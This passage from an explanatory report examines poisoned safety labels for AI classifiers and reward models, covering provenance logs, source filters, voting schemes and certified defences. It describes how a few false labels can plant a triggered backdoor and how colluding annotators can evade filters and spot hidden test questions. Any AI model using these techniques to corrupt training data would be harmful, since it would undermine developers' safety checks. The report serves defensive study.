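Public reports will contain far more thefts by extortion gangs than corrupted safety labels, even if both happen. The gangs announce their thefts because victims pay only if they know about them. Someone who corrupts labels has a reason to stay quiet, since the attack works only as long as nobody finds the bad labels.

Poisoned labels can also be too few to stand out. Suppose a classifier's training set of 33,000 examples contains 32 poisoned ones, as in the experiments of Bowers and colleagues. A reviewer who checks a random 1% of the set has about a 28% chance of sampling at least one of the 32. If honest mistakes affect another 1% of all the labels, the sample should also contain about three of those, and the reviewer would have little reason to think a fourth was deliberate. Poisoned preference labels are even harder to spot, because even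 clean reward models often disagree with preference labels.

The attack might also go unnoticed in the finished model. OpenAI caught the sycophantic update quickly because it affected conversations with everyone. A backdoor affects only people who use the trigger, and a shifted boundary on one class of toxins affects only people who ask about those toxins. Most of these people would be trying to get dangerous answers and would not report getting them.

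There may also be few attacks to find. Someone who corrupts labels can't be sure that the developer will use them, and has to wait for a model to be trained and released to see the effect. Someone who tries a jailbreak sees the result the same day and needs no access to the training data. The spammers who flooded Gmail with false reports were attacking a filter that kept learning from its users, and they could check the result by sending another email. Few people outside a chatbot company can influence its model's training and check the effect so easily.

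Even after a known break-in, investigators may find it easier to establish what the intruder copied than what they changed. Investigators can check software against an official copy. Hartman reports that after the attack on LiteLLM, auditors compared versions 1.78.0 through 1.82.6 with the original code and confirmed that only the two known malicious versions had been altered. To check safety labels the same way, a company would need an earlier copy that the intruder couldn't have reached, or a reliable record of every change since.

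## Can records of where labels came from limit the damage?

Good records make it hard to change a label secretly once an annotator has supplied it. They also help a developer who finds one bad label to find others from the same source. But they don't show whether the original label was right, and a dishonest annotator's false labels can have perfect records.

### What to record about a label

A label's provenance is the record of who made or changed it, when and how. The table lists entries that would help against the attacks described so far.

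| Entry | What a developer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Annotator, whether a person or a model | Recheck everything from a source that supplied a false label |
| Time | Find labels made or changed during a break-in |
| Instructions the annotator saw | Tell a false label from a correct reading of an older policy |
| Version of the labelling tool | Find labels that passed through altered software |
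| Later edits and their authors | Restore the earlier label |
| Reviewer | Recheck other changes that the same person approved |
| Rule for assigning the item | Look for steered assignments |
| Seed example, if a model wrote the item | Remove every variant of a corrupted seed |

With records of who supplied each label, finding one deliberately false label in Aegis2.0 would mean rechecking about 2,400 labels from one annotator instead of all 29,048 that people supplied.

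The records are useful only if an attacker can't rewrite them too. The simplest protection is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one label from "unsafe" to "safe" produces a completely different code, so a developer who kept the original code can detect the change. Hashes can also stop some cheap attacks on large image datasets. Some of these datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can change what developers download from it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with other US agencies and cyber agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, estimates that buying enough addresses to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60.

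An intruder who can replace both the label and the stored hash gets past this check. A digital signature prevents that, because the annotator creates it with a secret key that the intruder doesn't have. Signatures on individual labels still don't reveal that someone has deleted a label or put back an old version. An append-only log does, because each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

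hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function. If someone alters or removes entry 50, the hashes no longer match from that point on. Whoever runs the log could recompute those hashes, so someone else needs to keep a copy of the latest hash.

### From the annotator to the training run

Suppose an annotator labels a request about a toxin. A contractor delivers the label to the developer, who stores it and later loads it into a training program. Someone could corrupt the label at any of these steps.

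| How the label becomes false | What would catch it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator lies | Nothing in the records | The false label, with a valid signature |
| The contractor changes it before delivery | The annotator's own signature | Any change, if only the contractor signs the file |
| An intruder edits the stored file | A hash or signature check before training | An edit signed with a stolen key |
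| An employee changes it through the usual system | A log entry naming the employee, if someone reads it | A change that a careless reviewer approves |
| The training software reverses it | A check of the software | A change in software that nobody checked |

Checking the data alone would not stop the altered training platform described earlier, which reverses labels in its own copy. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) therefore extends the same kind of authentication to the training software and the finished model.

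The log should also cover legitimate changes. If a log recorded the Aegis2.0 team's decision to count "needs caution" labels as safe, including who made it and why, a later reviewer could distinguish it from tampering.

### Testing each source's labels

Developers can also use provenance to look for bad sources before an attack does any damage. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed a filter that judges each source by its effect on the trained model. It needs a trusted reference set, a small set of labels that someone has verified independently. The filter works as follows:

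1. Choose an entry in the provenance record, such as the annotator, and group the untrusted data by it.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without the first group.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on the trusted reference set.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, discard the group permanently.
5. Repeat with the next group, using whatever data remains.

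An earlier method, Reject on Negative Impact, tested examples one at a time. Testing whole groups requires far fewer training runs and makes the damage easier to detect, because a single false label rarely changes a model's accuracy measurably.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter on simulated networks in which an attacker controls some of the devices that send in data. In one experiment, ten honest devices and two compromised ones supplied 1,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned. The attack cut a simple classifier's accuracy by about 20% on average. The filter began to help when the trusted reference set had 120 examples, and with 280 it did almost as well as perfect detection.

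In a second test, on handwritten digits, the filter helped with as few as 90 trusted examples. But the training set had only 120 examples, so the developer would have to verify nearly as many as it wanted to filter.

The next table shows accuracy on the first kind of data when each device supplied 50 examples. A classifier that guessed between the two classes would score about 50%.

| Devices compromised | Perfect detection | No filter | With filter |
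|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| 20% | 93% | 62% | 73% |
| 30% | 93% | 50% | 73% |
| 40% | 93% | 50% | 74% |
| 50% | 92% | 50% | 83% |
| 60% | 92% | 50% | 73% |
| 70% | 91% | 50% | 56% |

The filter recovered a lot of accuracy under heavy attack but slightly reduced it when only a tenth of the devices were compromised, probably because it discarded data from some uncompromised devices. The number of examples per device also mattered. When each device supplied 100, the filter stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

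These results are weak evidence about safety labels. The classifiers were far simpler than a language model, and each compromised device sent only poisoned data. A dishonest annotator could label most items correctly, and the developer would then lose many good labels by discarding that person's work.

IBM, where the researchers worked, has since applied to patent the approach in *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020). The application isn't evidence that the approach works on newer models. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), by an overlapping team, describes a separate method for detecting backdoors by examining a model's internal activations.

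### Why a backdoor passes the test

Baracaldo and colleagues designed their filter to stop an attacker who wants to make the whole model inaccurate, but a backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

Suppose an annotator supplies 2,400 labels, including 32 false ones on requests that contain a trigger. The trusted reference set has 300 ordinary requests, none with the trigger. A model trained with this annotator's labels will classify those 300 requests about as well as a model trained without the labels. It may do slightly better, because it has 2,368 more correct labels. The filter therefore keeps the annotator's labels, including the 32 that create the backdoor.

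A reference set full of jailbreaks might reveal the weakened area that some backdoors leave around the trigger, but it isn't reliable either. When Bowers and colleagues poisoned classifiers trained on Anthropic's internal data, neither poisoned version did much worse on fixed collections of weaker and stronger jailbreaks.

The test becomes useful again if the developer learns the trigger, perhaps by catching someone using it. The developer can then add correctly labelled examples containing the trigger to the reference set and see which group's removal eliminates the exception. But searching the training data for the trigger and reading the provenance records would then be quicker.

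Several accounts working together can also defeat the filter without a backdoor. If a topic has seven correct "unsafe" labels and five dishonest accounts each add two false "safe" labels, a classifier that follows the majority will wrongly treat the topic as safe. Removing any one account still leaves eight false labels against seven correct ones, so the classifier's answer doesn't change and the filter discards none of them. Removing all five accounts would fix the problem, but the filter doesn't test that.

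Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion for later work. They also suggested a variant that starts from a model trained only on trusted data and adds one source at a time. They expected this variant to work better when much of the untrusted data is poisoned, but didn't test it.

### Protecting the trusted reference set

The trusted reference set used to decide which sources to keep is itself a small label set. If a 280-item set covered topics in the same proportions as GuardZoo, it would have about two items on child abuse. Someone who reversed those two labels could make a corrupted source look accurate on that topic and an honest one look harmful.

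Baracaldo and colleagues give an example of how false labels in the test data can hide an attack. They generated 200 clean points along a line, with the true boundary at 0, and added 30 poisoned points from one source. They trained on half of all the points and evaluated on the other half.

| Data from the poisoned source | Learned boundary | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In both halves | 2.84 | 82% |
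| Removed from training only | −0.20 | 78% |
| Removed from both halves | −0.20 | 93% |

Removing the source from the training data moved the boundary almost to the right place, but measured accuracy fell. The evaluation half still contained the source's false labels, so the better model's correct answers on those examples were counted as errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have put the poisoned data back.

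They use this result in a version of the filter for developers with no trusted data. It judges each source only on evaluation examples from the other sources, so the developer must know where the evaluation labels came from. Their main experiments tested only the version with a trusted reference set.

A developer can reduce the risk by having different people label the reference set, storing it where training staff can't edit it, and including extra examples of rare dangers. For some topics, though, few people are qualified to label examples. The filter is also more likely to keep labels from annotators who agree with whoever labelled the reference set, so it may discard an honest annotator's labels as if they were poison because that person holds different values.

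### Official advice and access inside companies

The most detailed official advice here is the guidance from the NSA and its partners, published in May 2025. The agencies recommend that developers:

- keep a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it has changed
- have whoever changes a dataset sign the new version, including data for training on human feedback
- check the database each time a training run uses it, and stop the run for a full audit if the check fails
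- limit access and protect the data from insiders as well as outside attackers
- consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known corruption.

The guidance announced in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) calls for user feedback to get the same protection as other training data, which would cover the thumbs-up votes that chatbot companies collect. The advice is voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that use AI. CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

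The agencies acknowledge that signed records attached to media files don't show whether the content is true, which is a basic limit of provenance. Some of their other advice fits backdoors poorly. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but this did not help in experiments by Bowers and colleagues. They also treat an abrupt change in performance as a sign of an attack and a gradual change as a sign that the input data has shifted, but a well-hidden backdoor may cause neither.

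Anthropic has published research on the danger from insiders, including a post in which Bowers and colleagues advise restricting access to classifier training data. The post doesn't describe the controls the company already uses.

Reviewing changes could be much more effective than the random 1% check described earlier, which had about a 28% chance of including any of 32 poisoned examples among 33,000. If all 32 arrived in one batch of 3,000 and reviewers can identify that batch from the log, checking 330 labels within it, the same number as before, has a 98% chance of including at least one. The reviewer still has to recognise the label as false, but a plainly harmful request marked "harmless" should be easy to notice. The advantage shrinks if the false labels arrive in many separate batches.

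A second person's approval also helps only if that person is independent. An insider who controls two accounts can approve their own changes, and the log will contain two valid signatures.

### What the records cost annotators

A signature proves only that someone used a particular key. Annotators can lend or sell their accounts, and one person may run several, so labelling companies have a reason to check who is working, though those checks can become intrusive.

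In October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, a US company that runs the labelling platform Outlier. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) reports more than 900,000 freelancers on the platform and lists Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale AI's customers. The freelancers' tasks include writing prompts and ranking answers, the kind of work that produces preference pairs.

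According to complaints filed with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, Outlier put advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, made workers repeat biometric identity checks, and failed to answer their requests for their own data (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*).

According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that one tool logged cursor movements and keyboard input, and the Dutch one lists connections to services including LinkedIn and Google. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that researchers could turn the recorded data into a video of an entire work session.

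Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". According to EconoTimes, the company said that it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. It also described a separate, opt-in tool that records screen activity on some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reported on 3 November that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

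Workplace monitoring platforms commonly share workers' data. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine platforms and found that all of them passed identifying details about workers, such as names and email addresses, to other companies.

Little of the tracking alleged at Outlier would help a developer trace a bad label. Sending data to an advertising network does not help verify labels. Identity checks can make it harder for one person to run many accounts, which is useful because colluding accounts can defeat Baracaldo's filter. Keystroke records might expose a script or a shared account, but deliberately marking a dangerous answer as the better one takes the same click as honest labeling.

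Detailed records also create security risks. The thieves who broke into Mercor took its experts' personal details, and the dishonest collector that Liu and colleagues simulated relied on records linking past judgments to particular people.

A developer can get most of the benefit with less exposure by identifying annotators in the log by code and having someone else keep the list of names. Whoever assigns the work shouldn't be able to look up an annotator's past labels. Keeping names out of the log also makes it easier to comply with European rules that let people have their personal data erased in some circumstances, because a company could delete a name from the list without breaking the log's chain of hashes.

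## How much protection comes from labelling each example several times?

Collecting several labels for each example removes most random mistakes and makes it hard for one dishonest annotator to mislabel a clear case. It helps much less against annotators who work together, and on borderline cases a single dishonest vote often decides the label. Developers can also train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their outputs by vote. This can come with a certificate, which is a proof that the result won't change if up to a stated number of training examples are corrupted. Most of the tested certificates are for classifiers far simpler than a language model.

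### Majority votes

Suppose 5% of votes are false, and that the false votes fall independently of one another. With one vote per example, 5% of labels are wrong. With three, a label is wrong only if at least two of the votes are false:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73%

With five votes, the figure is 0.12%. A developer using three votes needs to pay for the third only when the first two differ, because it can't change the label when they agree. If two annotators agree 76% of the time, this takes an average of 2.24 votes per example.

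False votes in an attack are not independent. If colluding annotators can choose which examples they judge, they need two votes to control each label on panels of three. They can therefore control 32 labels, as many as Bowers and colleagues needed to backdoor a safety classifier, with 64 votes. In a set of 8,000 examples with three votes each, that is 0.27% of the votes. Moving to panels of five requires another 16,000 votes from the developer and another 32 from the attackers.

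Random assignment is a much cheaper defence. If colluders cast 5% of the votes and can't choose their examples, they win about 0.73% of the panels. To control the labels on 32 requests that contain a trigger, they would need about 4,400 such requests in the pool. Honest majorities would label nearly all the others correctly, and the classifier would learn from those labels to ignore the trigger. But this defence requires that annotators can't skip or trade tasks and that the organiser is honest, because whoever assigns the tasks can steer the result without any false votes.

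Voting also doesn't protect against changes made after the votes are counted. An insider who edits the finished file, or a training platform that reverses labels, can change the outcome however many people labelled each example. A developer who keeps the individual votes somewhere safe can at least recount them.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A simple majority counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed the standard remedy in 1979. Their model estimates each annotator's reliability without knowing any of the true labels:

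1. Take the majority vote on each example as a first guess at its true label.
2. Use the guesses to estimate how often each annotator says "safe" when the truth is "unsafe", and the reverse.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

In the simplest case, an annotator who is right with probability p gets a weight of

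log(p / (1 − p))

This weight is 2.94 for an annotator who is right 95% of the time, 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, and zero for one who guesses. One annotator at 95% therefore outweighs three at 70%. An annotator who is nearly always wrong gets a negative weight, which reverses their votes.

This works well against carelessness and crude sabotage, but an attacker who is honest almost all the time keeps almost all of their weight. Suppose an annotator with 2,400 labels is normally right 95% of the time but deliberately mislabels 32 of them. Their accuracy falls to 93.7% and their weight to 2.70. Two such colluders on a panel still easily outvote an honest colleague.

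The model may even rate colluders as more reliable than honest annotators. It assumes that people make mistakes independently, so it counts agreement as a sign of accuracy, and annotators who copy one another always agree. If the colluders win the vote on most examples, most of the model's initial labels will match theirs, and it will rate the honest minority as unreliable.

Hidden test questions avoid this circularity. The developer mixes in examples with known answers and checks each annotator against them. If five of the questions concern toxins, someone who lies about every toxin will get all five wrong, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The questions won't expose someone who lies only about requests containing a secret trigger, unless a test question contains that trigger.

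Test questions also need undisputed answers, which examples near the boundary rarely have. If the test questions are all easy, an annotator can answer them correctly and still shift the boundary by mislabelling harder examples. Colluding annotators can also identify test questions by comparing the examples they were given. If each real example goes to three people, an example given to ten people is probably a test.

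### When most annotators may be dishonest

A developer can sometimes get good results even if most annotators are attackers. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied a manager who uses other people's ratings to pick the best items from a large collection. An unknown share α of the raters is reliable. The others can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Each rater gets randomly chosen items, and the manager also rates a few items.

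The method assumes that reliable raters roughly agree. Their ratings then form a cluster containing at least a share α of all raters, and at most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. If 20% of raters are reliable, the manager compares their own ratings with at most five candidate clusters. Two raters rarely judge the same item, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings by assuming that a few shared patterns explain most of them. It also credits every rater with the same number of top items, so that a spammer can't gain influence by giving full marks to half the collection.

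The manager needs the personal ratings if fewer than half the raters are reliable, because the attackers could then imitate the reliable raters exactly, but with the items shuffled. Both groups would be equally consistent, so the manager couldn't tell from their ratings which one to believe. The manager's own ratings resolve this, much as a trusted reference set does.

Leaving out constants, the number of ratings required is

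1 / (βα³ε⁴) from each rater and log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²) from the manager

β is the share of items to keep, and ε is how far their average quality may fall below the best possible selection, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of ratings required from the manager and from each rater doesn't grow with the collection, provided the number of raters does. To keep half the items with ε = 0.1 when 80% of the raters are reliable, the manager must supply a manageable 640 or so ratings, but each rater must supply about 39,000. Halving ε multiplies each rater's work by 16. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number required from each rater is probably higher than necessary.

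As it stands, the theorem is of little use to a small labelling team. When items outnumber raters, each rater's quota rises in proportion to the number of items per rater, and with too few raters the quota exceeds the number of items that exist. In this example the guarantee would require roughly 39,000 raters, while Aegis2.0 had 12 annotators. The guarantee also covers only average quality, which is too weak to rule out a backdoor. With ε = 1%, a selection of 10,000 examples could still include 100 completely false ones.

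The theorem also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and rank the items in roughly the same order as the manager. Both assumptions may fail for safety labels when raters hold different views about what is harmful.

### Why a dissenting vote proves little

Annotators of chatbot answers often disagree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that annotators whom OpenAI had screened for agreement agreed with one another 76% of the time, and Anthropic's annotators 63% of the time. Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time.

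At those rates, 36% and 56% of three-person panels, respectively, would split two to one even if every annotator were honest. Suppose colluders control 32 of 8,000 panels and the honest annotator on each of the 32 dissents. Even at the higher rate of agreement, a developer who investigated every split panel would have to check about 2,900 examples to find those 32.

A single dishonest annotator also has more influence when honest annotators disagree. If two honest annotators differ on 24% of examples, a dishonest third decides the label on all of those. Honest annotators probably differ on more than 24% of examples near the boundary. A panel of three therefore protects the labels of plainly harmful requests from one dishonest annotator much better than it protects the labels of boundary examples.

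Agreement tends to be higher on clear cases. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, measured agreement between human annotators and GPT-4o using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts. If there were two labels, and the annotators and GPT-4o each used both equally often, those scores would correspond to agreement on about 86% and 78% of prompts.

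Experts don't reliably agree on labels. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers about mental health after receiving the same instructions. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually want as a minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Because their disagreements ran in consistent directions, adding more raters won't average them out. A larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of whichever mix of views the developer recruited.

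However, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports far better agreement on a closely related task. Clinicians who rated chatbots' handling of suicide risk reached a reliability of 0.77, and adding GPT-4o as another rater lowered it by only 0.01. The two studies used different scales, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, and both gave raters a rubric. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the way a developer defines the task strongly affects agreement, and a dissenting label is more informative when honest raters seldom disagree.

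Language models are cheap extra labellers, but they may share the same bias. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had two clinicians and the study's author judge 50 answers to medical questions that lacked important details. One clinician considered 52% of the answers appropriate and the other 70%. All four language models that judged the same answers were more lenient than the stricter clinician. A panel of such models could be unanimous and still put the boundary in the wrong place, even without an attacker.

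Comparing annotators' labels with their own past labels might reveal more than comparing them with the majority's. Oesterling and colleagues describe each text by which of 483 safety-related concepts it contains, such as ammunition, and learn which concepts lead a particular annotator to say "unsafe". The resulting models classify a text as safe unless it contains concepts that count against it, so a plainly harmful request marked "safe" would conflict with that annotator's usual rule. But these models are only somewhat more than 80% accurate, so an honest annotator with 2,400 labels could produce several hundred conflicts, and 32 more would be hard to notice.

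### Letting separately trained models vote

Redundancy can also be added after labelling. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new item. An example's group depends only on its own content, so adding or removing one example affects only one model.

Suppose 50 models judge a request, and 40 say "unsafe" while 10 say "safe". Each model that an attacker turns takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the lead of 30 shrinks by 2. In general, the verdict survives any corruption that affects at most

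(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

models, rounded down. Fewer than 15 added examples can't overturn this verdict. With exactly 15 the vote is tied, and the outcome depends on which label the developer has chosen to win ties. A flipped label also affects only one model if the grouping ignores labels. If an attacker rewrites an example, it may leave one group and join another, which affects two.

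The guarantee holds however the attacker chose the examples, and it applies to each request separately, including one that contains a trigger. But it means only that the corrupted examples didn't change the verdict, which could still be wrong if models trained on clean data would all make the same mistake.

Even a unanimous vote can withstand at most half as many corrupted examples as there are models. To rule out a backdoor from 32 added examples, a developer would need at least 64 models, all in agreement. Splitting 8,000 training examples among them would give each model 125. With only 1,000 labels, even 50 models would get 20 each.

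Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on handwritten digits and on small photographs, each with ten categories. The last column gives the amount of corruption that can't change the correct verdict on at least half of the test images.

| Task | What the attacker can corrupt | Models | Labels per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Corruption tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
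| Digits | Images and labels | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 images added or removed |
| Digits | Images and labels | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 images added or removed |
| Photographs | Images and labels | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 images added or removed |
| Photographs | Images and labels | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 images added or removed |
| Photographs | Labels only | 50 | 1,000 | 89% | 91% | 25 labels flipped |
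| Photographs | Labels only | 250 | 200 | 86% | 90% | 124 labels flipped |
| Photographs | Labels only | 1,000 | 50 | 76% | 89% | 392 labels flipped |

Voting made up for the low accuracy of the individual digit classifiers, which were right only half the time with 20 labels each. It didn't for photographs, because splitting the data further made the models so inaccurate that the guarantee shrank.

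The results in the last three rows are much better because every model could learn from all the images without their labels. The models first learned which images resemble one another, and then needed few labels to name the categories. A safety classifier built on a language model starts with a similar advantage, since the language model has already learned a lot about which requests are alike. But this version of the guarantee assumes that the attacker can't change the examples themselves, so it doesn't cover most backdoors, which require a trigger in the text.

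*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an item right, a training set of N examples can tolerate on the order of N/n corrupted ones. With 1,000 labels and a task that needs 20 clean examples, that is around 50, while partition voting with 50 models tolerates at most 25. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as it uses the learner that needs the fewest examples. A developer would then gain more from a base model that learns from fewer examples than from a better voting scheme.

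Training need not take much more compute, because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. Running the models would take much more, since every request would have to go through 50 large classifiers. Fifty probes like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' system would add far less compute, since they could all use the same activations.

### Adding noise to the labels

Randomised smoothing takes a vote among classifiers trained on many noisy copies of the whole training set. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) imagine flipping each label at random with probability q and training a classifier on the result, for every possible pattern of flips. The final prediction is the one with the most votes, where each classifier's vote is weighted by the probability of its pattern of flips.

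A few malicious flips are hard to distinguish from the random ones, so they can change the overall vote only a little. If a share p of the vote supports the verdict, it can't change as long as the attacker flips at most

log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) × log(q / (1 − q)))

labels. If 99% of the vote agrees, this guarantees safety against 4 flips when q is 30% and against 80 when q is 45%. More noise hides more malicious flips, but it also spoils the training data and makes such a large majority harder to get.

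Nobody could run this procedure literally, because by the formula a guarantee against 500 flips with 30% noise would need a dissenting share of the vote below about 1 in 10¹⁴⁷, which no amount of sampling could confirm. Rosenfeld's team instead use a linear classifier on fixed features, fitted by least squares. Its score for a new item is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can calculate, without training any noisy copies, a limit on how often random flips would reverse the item's classification.

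The test task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images. The certified columns give the share of test images that the classifier gets right and would still get right under any choice of flips.

| Labels flipped | Undefended model under attack | Certified, 30% noise | Certified, 45% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 94.0% | 78.6% |
| 100 | 91.6% | 89.2% | 75.4% |
| 500 | 46.7% | 74.7% | 70.0% |
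| 1,000 | 15.0% | 57.3% | 65.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 40.9% | 59.5% |

The comparison holds the defence to a stricter standard than the undefended classifier. The certified figures hold against every possible attack, even if the attacker picks a different set of 500 labels to flip for each image. The undefended figures come from attacks that the researchers call rudimentary, so a better attack would push them lower. However, a classifier that always answered "1" would score about 50% however many labels were flipped, so some of the certified figures at 1,000 and 2,000 flips are of little or no use.

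Small training sets gained the most. On a task with 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, 23 or fewer label flips could change the undefended model's answer on more than 99% of test images. The smoothed classifier was certifiably right on 81.3% of test images against up to 23 flips. The team also tried the method on 25,000 film reviews, represented by averages of word vectors. There the classifier was right only about 79% of the time without an attack, and the researchers expected better text features to help considerably.

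Levine and Feizi later far surpassed the result on 1s and 7s, guaranteeing 95.5% accuracy against up to 5,952 flipped labels, almost 46% of the total. They first sorted the images into two clusters without using the labels, then used a vote of all the labels to decide which cluster contained the 1s. Nearly half the labels could be false because they were used only for that one decision. Requests don't divide so neatly into safe and unsafe. A legitimate question about a pathogen may resemble a dangerous question about the same pathogen more than it resembles a bread recipe, so labels are needed to determine where the boundary between safe and dangerous questions lies.

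### Very small sets and data that keeps arriving

With five examples per category, a developer can hardly divide the data among 50 models. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) provides a guarantee designed for this situation. A large pretrained model converts each text or image into a list of numbers, and the classifier measures how far a new item is from every labelled example. For each category, it discards an equal number of the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest, then chooses the category with the smallest average.

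Suppose a harmful request is at distances of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 from the five "unsafe" examples, and 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 from the five "safe" ones. Discarding the two smallest and two largest distances in each category leaves 3 and 8, so the request is classified as "unsafe". An attacker who replaces two examples in each category can raise the "unsafe" distance to 5 at most, by removing the two nearest examples, and lower the "safe" distance to 7 at most, so the classification stays the same whatever the replacements contain. If three of the five examples in a category are corrupt, the attacker controls its middle distance and the guarantee no longer holds.

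In tests on images and newsgroup posts, FCert was about as accurate as standard methods when nobody had tampered with the data, and more robust than partition voting under attack. However, it requires a trustworthy pretrained model and leaves defending against backdoors to later work. Newsgroup topics are also easier to tell apart than safe and unsafe requests on one topic. A single "unsafe" category would have to cover everything from fraud to nerve agents, so a developer would probably need separate examples for each danger.

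Companies that train chatbots on users' votes have a different problem, because an attacker can watch each update and adjust. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate a limit on the long-run damage such an attacker can do, assuming that each new data point has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker.

The simplest case is a running average of user ratings between −1 and 1. If honest ratings average 0.5 and the attacker supplies 5% of the total, the worst they can do is always submit −1. The long-run average then falls to

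0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.425

and watching the updates can't push it any lower. For linear classifiers the calculation is much harder, because an example's effect depends on the current state of the model. Bose and colleagues solve a relaxed version that gives a safe upper limit. They then use it to choose training settings, such as the size of each update, that balance accuracy against robustness.

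They applied this to reward learning with HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people have scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The reward model was a weighted sum of fixed features from BERT, an older language model. It was vulnerable to adaptive attacks when its settings were badly chosen, and more robust when they used the certificate to choose them. The certificate limits the average loss but not the error on any particular answer, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

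### What remains uncertified for language models

Partition voting could in principle protect a safety classifier built from a full language model, because the proof doesn't depend on the type of model. But training must be exactly repeatable, with a fixed order of examples and fixed random choices. The guarantee also covers only changes to the data that the developer divided up. If all 50 models start from the same pretrained model and someone has planted a backdoor in it, all 50 could inherit the backdoor.

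Protection is also harder when a pipeline turns each seed into several training examples. In Huang and colleagues' attack, 18 corrupted seeds produced about 60 training examples. If these were scattered among the groups, they could affect 60 models, and a developer would need at least 120 models to rule out any effect on a verdict. If all the variants of a seed went into the same group, the 18 seeds could affect at most 18 models, and 36 models might be enough.

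A developer could also put all of an annotator's labels in one group, so that the guarantee covered a number of dishonest annotators instead of a number of false labels. If there were 12 annotators and their models voted 10 to 2, no three annotators could change the verdict, however many labels they falsified. But each model would learn one person's standards, so honest differences in values would make many of the votes closer.

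Reward models are further from a useful guarantee. The certificates from Rosenfeld's and Bose's teams require fixed features, but developers usually adjust the whole language model when they train a reward model. Bose and colleagues left that case to future research. Even a certified reward model wouldn't certify the chatbot, because a guarantee that one answer outranks another covers only that comparison, and reinforcement learning depends on the scores of many new answers. Direct preference optimisation doesn't avoid the difficulty, since the resulting model still writes open-ended text instead of choosing between two labels. To use partition voting with this method, a developer would have to train dozens of chatbots on separate preference data and have them vote on each word.

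## Can corrupted labels be found by looking for anomalies?

Anomaly detection can help a developer choose which labels to recheck first, but it is too inaccurate to use for choosing which to delete. It also flags many uncorrupted labels near the safety boundary, and deleting those can itself do damage. Unlike the certified defences, it is something developers can already use with full language models.

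Detection methods use four signs of a bad label: a high loss, disagreement with the labels of similar examples, a harmful effect on the trained model, and unusual activations inside it.

### Loss and confident learning

The simplest filter trains a model, then discards the examples with the highest loss. If the model gives a request a 95% probability of being unsafe, the label "unsafe" has a loss of 0.05 and the label "safe" has a loss of 3.0.

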